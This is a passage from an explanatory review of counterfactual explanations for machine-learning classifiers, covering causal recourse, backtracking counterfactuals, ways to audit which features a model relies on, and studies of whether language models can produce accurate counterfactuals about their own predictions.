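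In their loan example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000, so she could qualify with a salary of $100,000 or with savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, and together these changes are enough. The counterfactual that changes only salary requires a raise two and a half times as large.

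In other cases, following the advice may not change the prediction. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice farmers who move their paddy uphill because a counterfactual with a higher altitude had a better predicted yield. If the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres, the new paddy is also colder, and the predicted yield may stay the same.

They prove that acting on exactly the features in δ generally leads to x_cf only if those features don't affect any others. They also present this as the condition for guaranteeing a changed decision, but that is too strict. The applicant who raises her income from 40 to 60 ends up at (60, 30) instead of (60, 20), and the lender still approves her, though she raised her income more than she needed to.

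Their alternative is to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input. They represent the world by a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each feature from its causes and from background conditions outside the model. An intervention replaces the equation for one feature with a chosen value and lets the effects follow. The search looks for the set of interventions A that minimises

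cost(A; x0), subject to f(x_A) ≠ f(x0), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x0)).

Here f is the classifier, F computes the features from the background conditions, F⁻¹ recovers those conditions from the features, and F_A is F after the intervention. For example, suppose savings equal half of income, plus a personal amount u, and an applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 12.

1. Work out her background conditions. Half of her income is 20, so u = 12 − 20 = −8.
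2. Replace the equation for income with the proposed value, say 58.
3. Recompute everything else. Her savings become 29 − 8 = 21, and her score is 58 + 2 × 21 = 100.

Her income therefore needs to rise by 18. Step 1 matters because she saves less than most people. With an income of 50, someone with u = 0 would have savings of 25 and get the loan, but she would have savings of 17, score only 84 and be refused. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) makes the general point that knowing how interventions affect a population is not enough for recourse, which also requires reasoning about what would have happened to the particular person.

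The result also depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose the first applicant, at (40, 20), receives a gift of 4 and a raise of 6. If she keeps saving half of her income, her savings rise by 4 + 3 to 27, and she scores 100. If an intervention instead sets her savings to 24, it cuts their link with income, so the raise adds nothing to them and she scores 94. Karimi and colleagues therefore allow additive interventions, which leave the existing causes in place. They also note that a single action, such as changing jobs, can directly alter several features.

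This affects Van Looveren and Klaise's claim that fixing selected features during the search can produce "actionable counterfactuals", which describe concrete steps a person can take. Fixing age prevents absurd advice. But if the lender fixes savings because the applicant can't raise them directly, the search reports that she needs 20 more income, when 10 would be enough. Karimi and colleagues have a separate category for features, such as a credit score, that a person may be unable to change directly but that can still change as a result of something else she does.

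They tested their method on German credit data to estimate how much effort it saves. One 32-year-old man had asked to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model rated him a risk. The nearest counterfactual required him to wait six years. Under their method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they expected to shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than following the nearest counterfactual. Across 50 people, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than their method for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

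The result could only go in this direction, because a search for the action that takes the least effort can't do worse than one of the actions it includes. The size of the reduction depends on the causal model, which Karimi and colleagues obtained by assuming which features affect which and fitting linear equations to the data, and no borrower tried the advice. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known and regard this as the main limitation of their approach, but they point out that reading actions directly off a counterfactual also assumes a causal model, one in which the features don't affect one another.

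Advice based on a correct causal model can still mislead. An applicant who is told that raising her income by 10 is enough might conclude that her savings don't matter and spend them. Beckers would therefore want the explanation to state which features she must leave alone. Here it would say that she needs an income of 50 instead of 40, provided that she lets her savings keep following her income rather than holding them at 20.

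### Breaking a law or changing the background

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) explains that the word "counterfactual" is ambiguous. In a deterministic world, causal laws and background conditions together fix everything that happens, so for an event to have been different, either a law must have failed or the background must have been different. An interventional counterfactual keeps the background and breaks a law, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps the laws and changes the background.

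They illustrate this with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. What if the first rifleman had not shot? On the interventional reading, he disobeys or his rifle jams, so the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner still dies. On the backtracking reading, he doesn't shoot because the captain gave no signal, and the captain gave no signal because the court issued no order, so the second rifleman doesn't shoot either and the prisoner lives. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people used both readings, and they backtracked more often when asked about the causes of an imagined event than about its effects.

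Changing the background raises the problem of which change to choose. Their definition handles this with a backtracking conditional, P_B(u* | u), which states how likely each alternative background u* is, given the actual background u. Usually it favours backgrounds close to the actual one. The joint probability of actually observing z and counterfactually observing y* is then

P_B(y*, z) = Σ P(u) · P_B(u* | u) · 1[Z(u) = z] · 1[Y(u*) = y*],

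where the sum runs over all pairs of u and u*. Each bracket contributes 1 if the laws produce that observation from that background, and 0 if they don't. The same laws appear on both sides.

To explain a prediction, von Kügelgen and colleagues suppose the model had given the other output, y*, and ask how that would most likely have come about. Their explanation is the input x* with the highest P_B(x* | y*, x, y), where x and y are the actual input and output.

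For the applicant at (40, 20), the background consists of her income and her personal savings amount u, which is zero. Let P_B be a normal distribution centered on these values, with the same standard deviation for both. Among the changes that would get her approved, the most likely is an increase of 5 in each. Her income is then 45, her savings are 22.5 + 5 = 27.5, and her score is 100. If income has twice the standard deviation of u, the most likely increases are 8 and 2, which give an income of 48 and savings of 26. The explanation therefore depends on the standard deviations chosen for P_B, which the model doesn't determine, just as an ordinary search depends on the choice of distance.

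Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that advice requires interventions. They argue that backtracking may suit someone who wants to understand, diagnose or contest a decision, partly because it keeps the counterfactual closer to real data and needs less causal knowledge. They prove that two causal models give the same backtracking counterfactuals if they produce the same features from every background, even if their causal arrows point in different directions.

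In the loan example, each person's savings are exactly half of their income. This rule could hold for different causal reasons: people may save half of what they earn, savings may be invested and generate the income, or family wealth may determine both.

| What determines what | Score if she raises income to 50 | Score if she raises savings to 25 | Closest approval by backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
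| Income determines savings | 100, approved | 90, refused | (50, 25) |
| Savings determine income | 90, refused | 100, approved | (50, 25) |
| Wealth determines both | 90, refused | 90, refused | (50, 25) |

Backtracking gives the same answer in all three worlds, so nobody has to find out which one is real. For the same reason, the applicant can't use the answer to decide what to do. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore assigns interventions to questions about action and backtracking to diagnosis, and adds that a backtracking explanation must meet further requirements before anyone can use it for recourse.

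Diagnosis in this sense doesn't always show which features the model relies on. Suppose the lender's model ignores savings and approves anyone with an income of at least 50. Under the exact rule, the backtracking explanation is still (50, 25), because no one with an income of 50 has savings of 20. It correctly describes the kind of applicant who would have got the loan, but it includes savings, which the model doesn't use. Wachter and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it holds all the other features at their actual values, whether or not the laws allow it. As von Kügelgen and colleagues observe, this makes it neither interventional nor backtracking in their sense. Ignoring the laws is a fault when giving advice, but an auditor needs to hold the other features fixed to isolate the effect of income on the output.

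### What a prototype knows about causes

A prototype-guided change looks most like backtracking. Suppose the prototype is a real approved applicant at (60, 30), and the search drops L_pred and ignores the L1 penalty. The search then moves in small steps from (40, 20) straight toward the prototype and crosses the decision boundary at (50, 25), which is the backtracking answer.

But the search gets there without using a causal law. It stays on the rule because x0 and the prototype both fit the rule, which happens to be a straight line. If the nearest approved applicant were an unusually heavy saver, the path would lead away from the rule. If savings rose faster than income, the rule would be a curve and a straight path would leave it too, although a search using an encoder trained on enough applicants might follow the curve more closely.

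The objective of Van Looveren and Klaise has no term for a causal law or a background condition. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) shows how a method could include them. It computes backtracking counterfactuals with a causal model built from neural networks, and reduces to existing methods for counterfactual explanations only as a special case.

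The three worlds in the table produce identical data, so the search finds the same prototype and counterfactual in each. The counterfactual fits the correlation between income and savings but doesn't show what causes it. Interpreting (50, 25) as "if you earn more, your savings will grow as a result" is correct in only one of the three worlds.

The breast-cancer data contain a similar case. The worst and mean radius of the cell nuclei tend to rise together, but neither causes the other, because both summarise the same nuclei. If a counterfactual with smaller radii changes the prediction from malignant to benign, that doesn't show that shrinking the nuclei would cure the patient.

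Extending the £500,000 house would add bedrooms and floor area, whereas building a partition wall would add only a bedroom. A prototype with more of both is consistent with an extension, but the search has no information about what either job would do.

### When the definitions agree

Beckers proves that if no input feature directly causes another, a condition he calls Independence, counterfactual dependence is the same whether all, some or none of the other features are held at their actual values. The changed features then have no effect on the others, so the others keep their actual values even when they are free to follow the change. Beckers adds that Independence rarely holds, although many methods for giving advice assume it.

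In the world where wealth determines both income and savings, the two features are perfectly correlated but still causally independent, because neither affects the other. The applicant needs 20 more income whether or not we hold her savings fixed, so the definitions that Beckers compares agree. Backtracking still gives (50, 25), because it changes her wealth.

For backtracking to agree with an ordinary search as well, each feature must have its own independent background condition, and both methods must measure closeness the same way. The background conditions are then the features themselves. If their spreads are equal, the most likely approved application is the one closest to the original by Euclidean distance, (44, 28). A guided search toward the prototype at (60, 30) would still return a point near (50, 25), because the prototype stays in the same place whether or not one feature affects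 the other.

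## How can reliance on a changed feature be tested?

A prototype-guided counterfactual can include changes that the model ignores, and the finished explanation looks the same either way. Anyone who can submit inputs to the model can check with a restoration test:

1. Run the model on x0 and x_cf to confirm that the predicted class differs.
2. Put one changed feature back to its original value and leave the other changes in place.
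3. Run the model again and record whether the new class survives, along with the probability if the model gives one.
4. Undo the restoration and repeat with the next changed feature.

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, but approves her in a counterfactual that raises her income and savings. If the model still approves her when only her savings return to their old level, she didn't need the extra savings. If it refuses her when only her income returns to its old level, the approval depended on the higher income, at least with the higher savings in place.

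It helps to record the probability as well as the class, because the class alone can exaggerate a small effect or hide a large one. If a search stops at an approval probability of 0.501 and restoring the original postcode lowers it to 0.499, the class reverts even though the postcode hardly matters. If the search stops at 0.70 instead, restoring the original savings could lower the probability to 0.55 without changing the class.

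### When single restorations mislead

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least £45,000 or savings of at least £10,000, and a guided counterfactual raises a refused applicant's income and savings above these levels. Restoring either feature alone to its original value leaves her approved, because the other still qualifies her. Testing each change separately would therefore suggest that neither mattered, but restoring both features brings back the refusal. Guided counterfactuals are prone to this redundancy because a prototype tends to move related features together.

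Interactions between features can also make unnecessary changes look necessary when each is tested alone. Suppose another lender requires an income of £45,000 and also checks that the city and postcode match. The applicant lives in Leeds and the prototype lives in York, so the counterfactual gives her a higher income, a new city and a new postcode. Restoring only the city or only the postcode creates a mismatch, so the model refuses her and both changes look necessary. But restoring the two together gives her a valid Leeds address, and the model approves her with the higher income as the only change.

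Sometimes a changed feature matters only because other features changed too. For example, a model might use the postcode only for self-employed people, and the counterfactual might turn an employee into a self-employed person with a new postcode. Restoring the original postcode may then reverse the decision, even though the postcode has no effect for the applicant as she is. The auditor can check this by changing only the postcode in x0 and comparing the scores before and after.

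Restoring pairs of features would reveal both the redundant savings and the matching address. Larger groups can cause the same problems, so a full test restores every combination. Ten changed features have 1,022 combinations, excluding none and all of them, which is a small number of predictions for most models. Testing every combination of the 30 tumour measurements isn't practical, but grouping the mean, error and worst value of each attribute leaves ten groups, which again gives 1,022 combinations. With images, restoring a single pixel rarely affects the prediction, so restoring whole strokes or regions makes more sense.

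A quicker routine restores the changed features to their original values one at a time, leaving each one restored if the counterfactual's predicted class stays the same. It needs one prediction per changed feature, but the result can depend on the order. In the example with income or savings, restoring income first leaves only savings in the explanation, and restoring savings first leaves only income. In the York example, the routine keeps all three changes because it never restores the city and postcode together.

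### Freeing one feature or fixing it

A restoration test compares only two values of each feature, and some other value might have had a different effect. Mothilal and colleagues allow for other values by running new counterfactual searches with restrictions on which features can change. They measure the two properties as follows:

- Necessity is the share of requested counterfactuals that the search finds when only the feature in question can change.
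- Sufficiency is the share it finds when every feature can change, minus the share it finds when the feature in question has to stay fixed.

Suppose an auditor asks for four counterfactuals for each of 200 applicants, or 800 in total. If the search finds 240 by changing income alone, the necessity of income is 30%. If it finds all 800 when every feature can change and 720 when income is fixed, the sufficiency of income is 10%.

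The researchers used these measures to test the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for 200 inputs from each dataset. On the German credit data, which have 20 features, the necessity of each of the top three was never above 50% and often below 30%. The other 17 features together had a necessity of almost 100%. On both the German credit and Adult data, fixing a top feature barely reduced the number of counterfactuals, so its sufficiency was close to zero.

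Lending Club's data contain one dominant feature, a loan grade that the company assigns partly from the applicant's credit score. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. When Mothilal and colleagues sought one counterfactual per input, changing only LIME's top feature nearly always produced one, but the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20%.

The necessity of a feature fell as the number of requested counterfactuals rose, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model relied on it less. The counterfactuals had to differ from one another, and the grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can give at most six. With eight requested, its necessity can't exceed 75%. A yes-or-no feature can give only one, which limits its necessity to 12.5%. The results for a single counterfactual are therefore the easiest to interpret.

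A model can also rely strongly on a feature that has low sufficiency. In the earlier example of a lender who gives 3 points per unit of one feature and 2 points per unit of another, an applicant can make up any shortfall with either feature alone. A counterfactual therefore still exists when one feature is held fixed, so each has zero sufficiency even though the score depends only on these two.

An auditor who relies on importance scores could miss features that affect a model's predictions. Mothilal and colleagues examined a neural network that uses 222 features to predict whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, that third feature was the severity level the triage nurse assigned. The counterfactuals also showed that changing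 demographic features such as race and gender could alter predictions. LIME gave these features little weight, so someone who used only LIME might have considered the model fair.

### Counting changes

With many counterfactuals, it's tempting to skip the tests and count how often each feature changes. Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, turn this count into an importance score. FLEX needs a trained model, a set of inputs with an unwanted prediction, and any method that can produce several counterfactuals for each. The score for feature j is

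F_j = (1/N) · Σ (share of input i's counterfactuals that change feature j),

where the sum runs over the N inputs. If savings change in four of one applicant's ten counterfactuals and in two of another's, their score across the two applicants is 0.3. For numerical features, the user can set a threshold so that small changes don't count. With a threshold of 0.1, a credit score that ranges from 300 to 900 has to move by more than 60.

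Keshtmand and colleagues trained random forests on two datasets and generated the counterfactuals with DiCE. For the overall scores, they used 200 inputs from each dataset and ten counterfactuals per input. In one dataset, which had 4,269 loan applications, the credit score changed in 76% of the counterfactuals, the loan term in 20% and the loan amount in 16%. SHAP ranked these three features highest, in the same order. Raising the threshold showed that the credit score often changed by only a small amount.

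The other dataset had 12,316 road accidents in Addis Ababa, and the counterfactuals changed the predicted severity from severe to minor. No feature dominated. Driving experience changed most often (34%), followed by the cause of the accident (33%) and the type of junction (29%), while the road surface changed in only 10%. The researchers also calculated scores for small regions, each made up of one accident and its four nearest neighbours. The correlation with the overall scores was 0.35 for a region of experienced drivers and 0.50 for a region of inexperienced ones, so the overall ranking was a poor guide to either region.

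In the region of experienced drivers, 42% of the counterfactuals changed driving experience. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident and that retesting them could help, though they want domain experts to investigate first. But every driver in this region had more than ten years' experience, so the search could only move them to a lower category. The result also comes from only 50 counterfactuals for five accidents. A restoration test could have shown how many of the changes to experience were needed to change the prediction. Even if all of them were, that would show only that the model relies on experience, not that experienced drivers are overconfident.

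A feature can change often because the search favours it, even if the model doesn't rely on it. In the two-feature example, where the lender's model uses only income, guided search without L_pred raises savings in every counterfactual, so FLEX would give both income and savings a score of 1. Conversely, Keshtmand and colleagues barred age and sex from changing in the accident data, so both would score zero even if the model relied on them heavily.

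Mothilal and colleagues had already calculated similar frequencies and found large differences between searches. For 98% of the inputs in the German credit data, the two features DiCE changed most often were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant supports. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th out of 20. Wachter and colleagues' method changed the credit amount most often. Both searches used the same model and inputs, so the difference must come from the searches themselves. For example, DiCE favors diverse counterfactuals, which tends to spread its changes over more features.

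Using the restoration test to count only the changes that each counterfactual needed would remove false alarms such as savings. The count would still omit any feature that the search never tried.

### Comparing successes with failures

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, also use the search's failures. For each input, they generate 50 counterfactuals that change the class and 50 altered inputs that don't. For every numerical feature, they estimate one smooth distribution of its values among the successes, p, and another among the failures, q. The importance of the feature is

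1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher of the two curves),

taking the lower or higher curve separately at each value. If p and q are identical, the importance is 0, and if they don't overlap at all, it is 1. Suppose the incomes of the successes spread evenly from £40,000 to £60,000 and those of the failures from £30,000 to £50,000. The curves share half of their area, and the higher curve covers an area of 1.5, so the importance of income is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67.

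The failed attempts act as a control for the search's tendency to change certain features. If the search changes savings in every attempt, but by similar amounts in successes and failures, savings gets a score close to zero, whereas FLEX would give it a score of 1.

This control works only if the search changes the features independently. The random sampling that Conti and colleagues used does this, but guided search doesn't. In the two-feature example, income and savings rise together toward the prototype. If the failures are points on this path below (0.5, 0.5) and the successes are points above it, the two groups' savings don't overlap, so CID would give savings an importance of 1, the same as income. Conti and colleagues note that their measure would capture such dependence between features, but this is a disadvantage for an auditor.

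The researchers tested CID on a diabetes dataset with a logistic regression and on a heart-disease dataset with a random forest. On the diabetes data, CID's four most important features overlapped with those of DiCE, SHAP and LIME by 46%, 57% and 53%, respectively. The researchers take this low agreement as a sign that CID complements the other methods. But the dataset has only eight features, so two random rankings would share half of their top four on average.

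Conti and colleagues tested which ranking was most faithful by replacing features with their average values in order of importance and measuring how far the model's probability fell. On the diabetes data, the average fall was 0.54 for CID and 0.13 for both SHAP and LIME, with wide margins of error. On the heart data, CID and LIME both scored about 1.8. An average fall in probability can't exceed 1, so those scores must be on a different scale or contain an error. Comparing the rankings with the logistic regression's weights would have been a more direct test.

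### Planting the answer

For most models, nobody knows the right ranking of features. Researchers can get around this by building a known answer into the data, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists as the "controlled synthetic data check". They plant a shortcut in the data, train a model on it and see whether the explanation reveals the shortcut. They also have to confirm that the model learned the shortcut, because if it didn't, an explanation that leaves the shortcut out is correct.

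In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities, after adding a watermark to every image. In one version of the data, the watermark was faint for 98% of the people who weren't smiling and bold for 98% of those who were. The network classified 94% of the validation images correctly, but these had the same pattern. On test images with equal numbers of all four combinations of smile and watermark, its accuracy was 51% overall and 7% for the worst combination, so it was clearly relying on the watermark.

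Delzer and Bender then looked at counterfactuals that changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling". In one, the person's mouth had become a smile. In another, the mouth was the same but the watermark was bolder. They call the second a false counterfactual because the person still isn't smiling. But it is better evidence about the network than the first, because it shows that the watermark alone can change the prediction.

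The generator that produced these images was trained on the same watermarked photographs. If a counterfactual adds both a smile and a bolder watermark, the watermark may have changed only because the two appeared together in the generator's training data. Restoring the faint watermark and rerunning the network would show whether the bolder one was needed to change the prediction.

Delzer and Bender ran similar tests on other images. Some of the shortcuts were planted, but the link between the size and maturity of ovarian follicles was already in the data. They also tried to detect the shortcuts with SpRAy, which makes a heatmap of the important pixels in each image and sorts the heatmaps into clusters. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to a different way of reaching the prediction. The table covers the versions in which the shortcut was strongest and the follicle images.

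| Task | Shortcut | Average accuracy over the four groups | Did SpRAy's clusters match the shortcut? | Average accuracy after retraining with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51% | Almost perfectly | 95% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51% | Poorly in the small groups | 80% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 73% | No | 79% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 55% | For one class only | 79% |
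| Maturity of follicles | Follicle size | 73% | Partly | 84% |

SpRAy was reliable only for the simplest shortcut. In the tissue images, it isolated a few with a black bar across them instead of finding the colour cast. For blond hair, it often grouped the photographs by background colour. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so the researchers marked most clusters by hand. They knew what to look for, and doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

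The last column is for Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which uses counterfactuals to repair the network. CFKD generates four counterfactuals for each image and has a teacher check whether the class has really changed. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but here it was a network trained on data without the shortcut. If the person with the bolder watermark still isn't smiling, CFKD adds that counterfactual to the training data, labelled "not smiling". CFKD gave the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets, counting both versions of the planted ones, but had no effect on the other version of the tissue data.

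These gains are indirect evidence that the counterfactuals exposed the shortcuts, since adding the images would probably have helped much less if their watermarks had stayed the same. The four other repair methods in the comparison needed labels for the shortcut. Even with correct labels, retraining the last layer on a small balanced sample usually helped little. RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to the shortcut, came second overall but also failed to improve results on that version of the tissue data. P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut from the network's internal representation, improved results on every dataset, though usually by less.

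The FakeMNIST experiment by Hvilshøj and colleagues tested prototype guidance, which Delzer and Bender did not. Guided search altered the digit as well as the coloured corner that determined the class. A test of a guided method with a planted shortcut should also include a model that ignores the shortcut. If most images of smiling people in the sample have a bold watermark, the prototype for "smiling" will probably have one too, and guided search may add it whether or not the model relies on it. Adding the watermark counts in the method's favour only if the method doesn't also add it for the model that ignores it.

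### Changing the model

Another control keeps the explanation method and changes the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for heatmaps. The test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. The weights can be replaced all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time. For a linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2, a gradient explanation consists of the two weights, so it changes whenever they do. If an explanation stays the same after the weights change, it is probably generic and uninformative about how the model decides, according to *Unifying VXAI*.

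*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports how much explanations changed when the last layer of a network was given random weights. The rank correlation between the old and new explanations was 0.30 for plain gradients and 0.11 for SHAP. A lower correlation means the method is more sensitive to the model.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* points out that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A method that picked features at random would pass easily. Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites evidence that some methods fail because of the researchers' choice of task, not because they ignore the model's weights.

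A literature search found no published randomisation test of prototype-guided counterfactuals. The standard test would probably be too easy to pass. Randomising the model's weights changes the labels it gives to the sample, which moves the prototypes and so changes the counterfactual. Guided search could therefore pass even without L_pred.

A stricter control replaces the model with one that assigns the same labels but relies on different features. In the two-feature example, guided search without L_pred fails this control because it gives the income model and the savings model the same counterfactual. That counterfactual therefore can't be evidence that a model uses income rather than savings.

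An auditor can train a stand-in model to imitate the lender's decisions without using one of the columns, such as income. If savings and income rise together, the stand-in may reproduce nearly all the decisions from savings. The auditor then runs the guided search on both models with the same settings. If the counterfactual for the stand-in raises income as much as the one for the lender's model, that change comes from the data and the search, because the stand-in can't use income.

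A counterfactual is more useful as advice if it still works after the lender retrains the model. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) describes a method for finding counterfactuals that keep their predicted class, with at least a chosen probability, when the model changes within set limits. But a counterfactual that works on many models is weaker evidence about any one of them. In the two-feature example, the models that rely on income, on savings or on both all approve an applicant at (1, 1), so her approval doesn't show which model the lender uses. Only one of them, the model with the income cutoff of 0.5, approves an applicant at (0.51, 0), so approval there would identify it.

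### Auditing one guided counterfactual

Suppose a lender requires 100 points and refuses an applicant who scores 85. The guided counterfactual scores 106. It raises her income from £30,000 to £42,000, her savings from £2,000 to £9,000 and her time in the job from one year to five, and it changes her from a tenant to a homeowner. Her debt stays the same. An auditor who can submit inputs and see the scores could test whether the model relies on each changed feature.

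1. Confirm both predictions. Record the search settings, including the target class, the number of neighbours, θ, κ and whether L_pred was on, because other settings might have changed other features.
2. Restore each changed feature, then every combination. Four features have 14 combinations besides none and all.
3. For any feature that seems to have no effect, try values across its whole range, with the other features first as in x0 and then as in x_cf.
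4. Run a new search in which only the features that the counterfactual left alone can change. Here that means debt.
5. Run the guided search on a stand-in that can't see the feature of most interest, and check that the stand-in labels the sample almost exactly as the lender's model does.
6. Repeat step 2 for a random sample of other applicants.

Some of the results from step 2 might look like this.

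| Restored features | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | Approve |
| Income | 94 | Refuse |
| Savings | 106 | Approve |
| Years in job | 102 | Approve |
| Housing | 101 | Approve |
| Years in job and housing | 97 | Refuse |

If the auditor could see only the decisions, she would need the last row to discover that both housing and time in the job matter. With the scores as well, she can learn this by restoring each feature on its own.

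| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Restoring income reverses the decision. | The approval needed the higher income, with the other three changes in place. |
| Restoring the years in the job lowers the score but not below 100. | The model uses this feature here, but the approval didn't need the change. |
| Restoring the years in the job and housing together reverses the decision. | With the higher income and savings in place, the approval needed at least one of these two changes. |
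| Restoring savings makes no difference in any combination. | Savings have no effect at these two values, whichever of the other changes are in place. |
| No other value of savings that she tries changes the score either. | The model probably ignores savings for this applicant, at least near x0 and x_cf. |
| Lowering debt alone gets the applicant approved. | The model also relies on debt here, although the guided counterfactual left it out. |
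| The search finds no counterfactual that changes only debt. | Very little. Debt may still affect the score, or the search may have missed an answer. |
| The stand-in without income gets nearly the same counterfactual. | The presence of income in the counterfactual is not evidence of reliance. The restoration result still is, because it came from the lender's own model. |
| The stand-in gets a different counterfactual. | The search responded to some difference between the models or their labels. This doesn't show that the lender's model uses income. |

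Only step 6 supports a claim about applicants in general. If restoring savings makes no difference for any of 200 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would matter for fewer than about 1.5% of the lender's applicants. That figure applies only to the savings values in the applicants' counterfactuals. If even one applicant's score changes when savings is restored, that proves the model uses savings.

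## What do counterfactuals show about language models?

A language model can serve as a classifier if the prompt allows only certain answers. A lender might give it an application written in prose and ask for "approve" or "refuse". A counterfactual is then an edited application that gets the other answer. Such an edit is harder to find and interpret than a change to a table of numbers.

Text changes in whole words or parts of words, so the gradient steps of guided search don't apply directly. A search can raise an income by £10, but it can't move the word "good" slightly toward "bad". Changing one word can also change several facts. Replacing "nurse" with "surgeon" changes the applicant's job, but it also suggests a higher income and perhaps a different gender. A single fact may also be spread over many words, so to change someone's gender, the editing procedure in *Counterfactual Test-Time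 Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) changes pronouns, gendered nouns, titles, first names and names inside email addresses.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between sentences either. Adding "not" to "the food was good" changes only one word but reverses the meaning, while "we enjoyed every dish" means much the same as the original but shares no words with it. As with tables, the choice of distance affects which counterfactual is closest.

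### Asking a model to explain itself

Many researchers skip the search and ask the language model for the edit. They ask it for a prediction, then ask it to edit the text so that its prediction would have been different. They then submit the edited text in a new conversation to see whether the prediction changes.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three tasks small enough that the closest counterfactual could be found by brute force. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (from age and education), whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors), and whether a patient has heart disease (from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol). Each feature could take only certain values, which gave fewer than 2,000 combinations per task, so the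 researchers could write out every combination as a short text and map each model's entire decision boundary.

They measured the size of a change with Gower's distance, which takes the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range and averages the shares. Suppose a house has three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 5,000 square feet, and adding one bathroom would be enough to change the prediction. The number of bathrooms ranges from 1 to 4, so adding one is a change of a third of the range, and averaging over the four features gives a distance of 0.08. Raising all four features to their maximum gives a distance of 0.59. The excess distance, the part beyond the closest counterfactual, is 0.51.

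The results for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, show the pattern. The three numbers in each cell are for income, house prices and heart disease. Excess distance is measured only for edits that changed the prediction.

| Request | Edits that changed the prediction | Average excess distance | Edits that matched a closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
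| The smallest counterfactual | around 40% | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 | 26%, 24%, 17.5% |

When o3 could make edits of any size, they went far past the decision boundary, but when it had to keep them small, most did not reach it. The other models had the same difficulty. On the income task, the average share of successful edits across all seven models fell from 97% to 36% when the prompt asked for the smallest change.

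Each kind of failure misleads in its own way. When o3 had to push a house above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That does change the prediction, but it shows only that the features matter as a group. An edit that falls short is worse as an explanation because it is false. A doctor who hears that a blood pressure of 125 would have changed the prediction, when it wouldn't, has learned something wrong about the model. (If she tests the claim, she at least learns that this change isn't enough.)

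Some of the edits resemble class prototypes. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, often chose someone aged 30 to 50 with a bachelor's degree when asked to turn a low earner into a high earner. The model may be describing a typical high earner, whether or not every change is needed to alter its prediction.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation. An unstable boundary doesn't explain the failures, at least for Llama, because 91% of its failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since o3 always picked the closest of four houses. In 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, another open model, they found no attempt to predict the model's own answer, and the reasoning often described the boundary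 as if it belonged to some other model. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

### Edits to ordinary text

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six datasets, most of them ordinary prose. They measured the size of an edit as the number of insertions, deletions and replacements (the edit distance), as a percentage of the longer text's length. The table shows their results for the simplest prompt. The last two columns are for Llama 3.3 70B.

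| Task | Edits that reached the target answer, range over seven models | Llama 3.3 70B | Size of its successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 33–90% | 90% | 30% |
| Income from census records | 0–100% | 67% | 9% |
| Mood of financial tweets | 65–88% | 88% | 48% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 42–99% | 94% | 42% |
| School mathematics | 0–13% | 13% | 5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 23–91% | 87% | 38% |

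The mathematics task asked for a new version of a problem with a particular answer. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the total with gummy worms. The answer is 16. Asked to make it 25, a Llama model changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the answer 22. When it then solved its own version, it got 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

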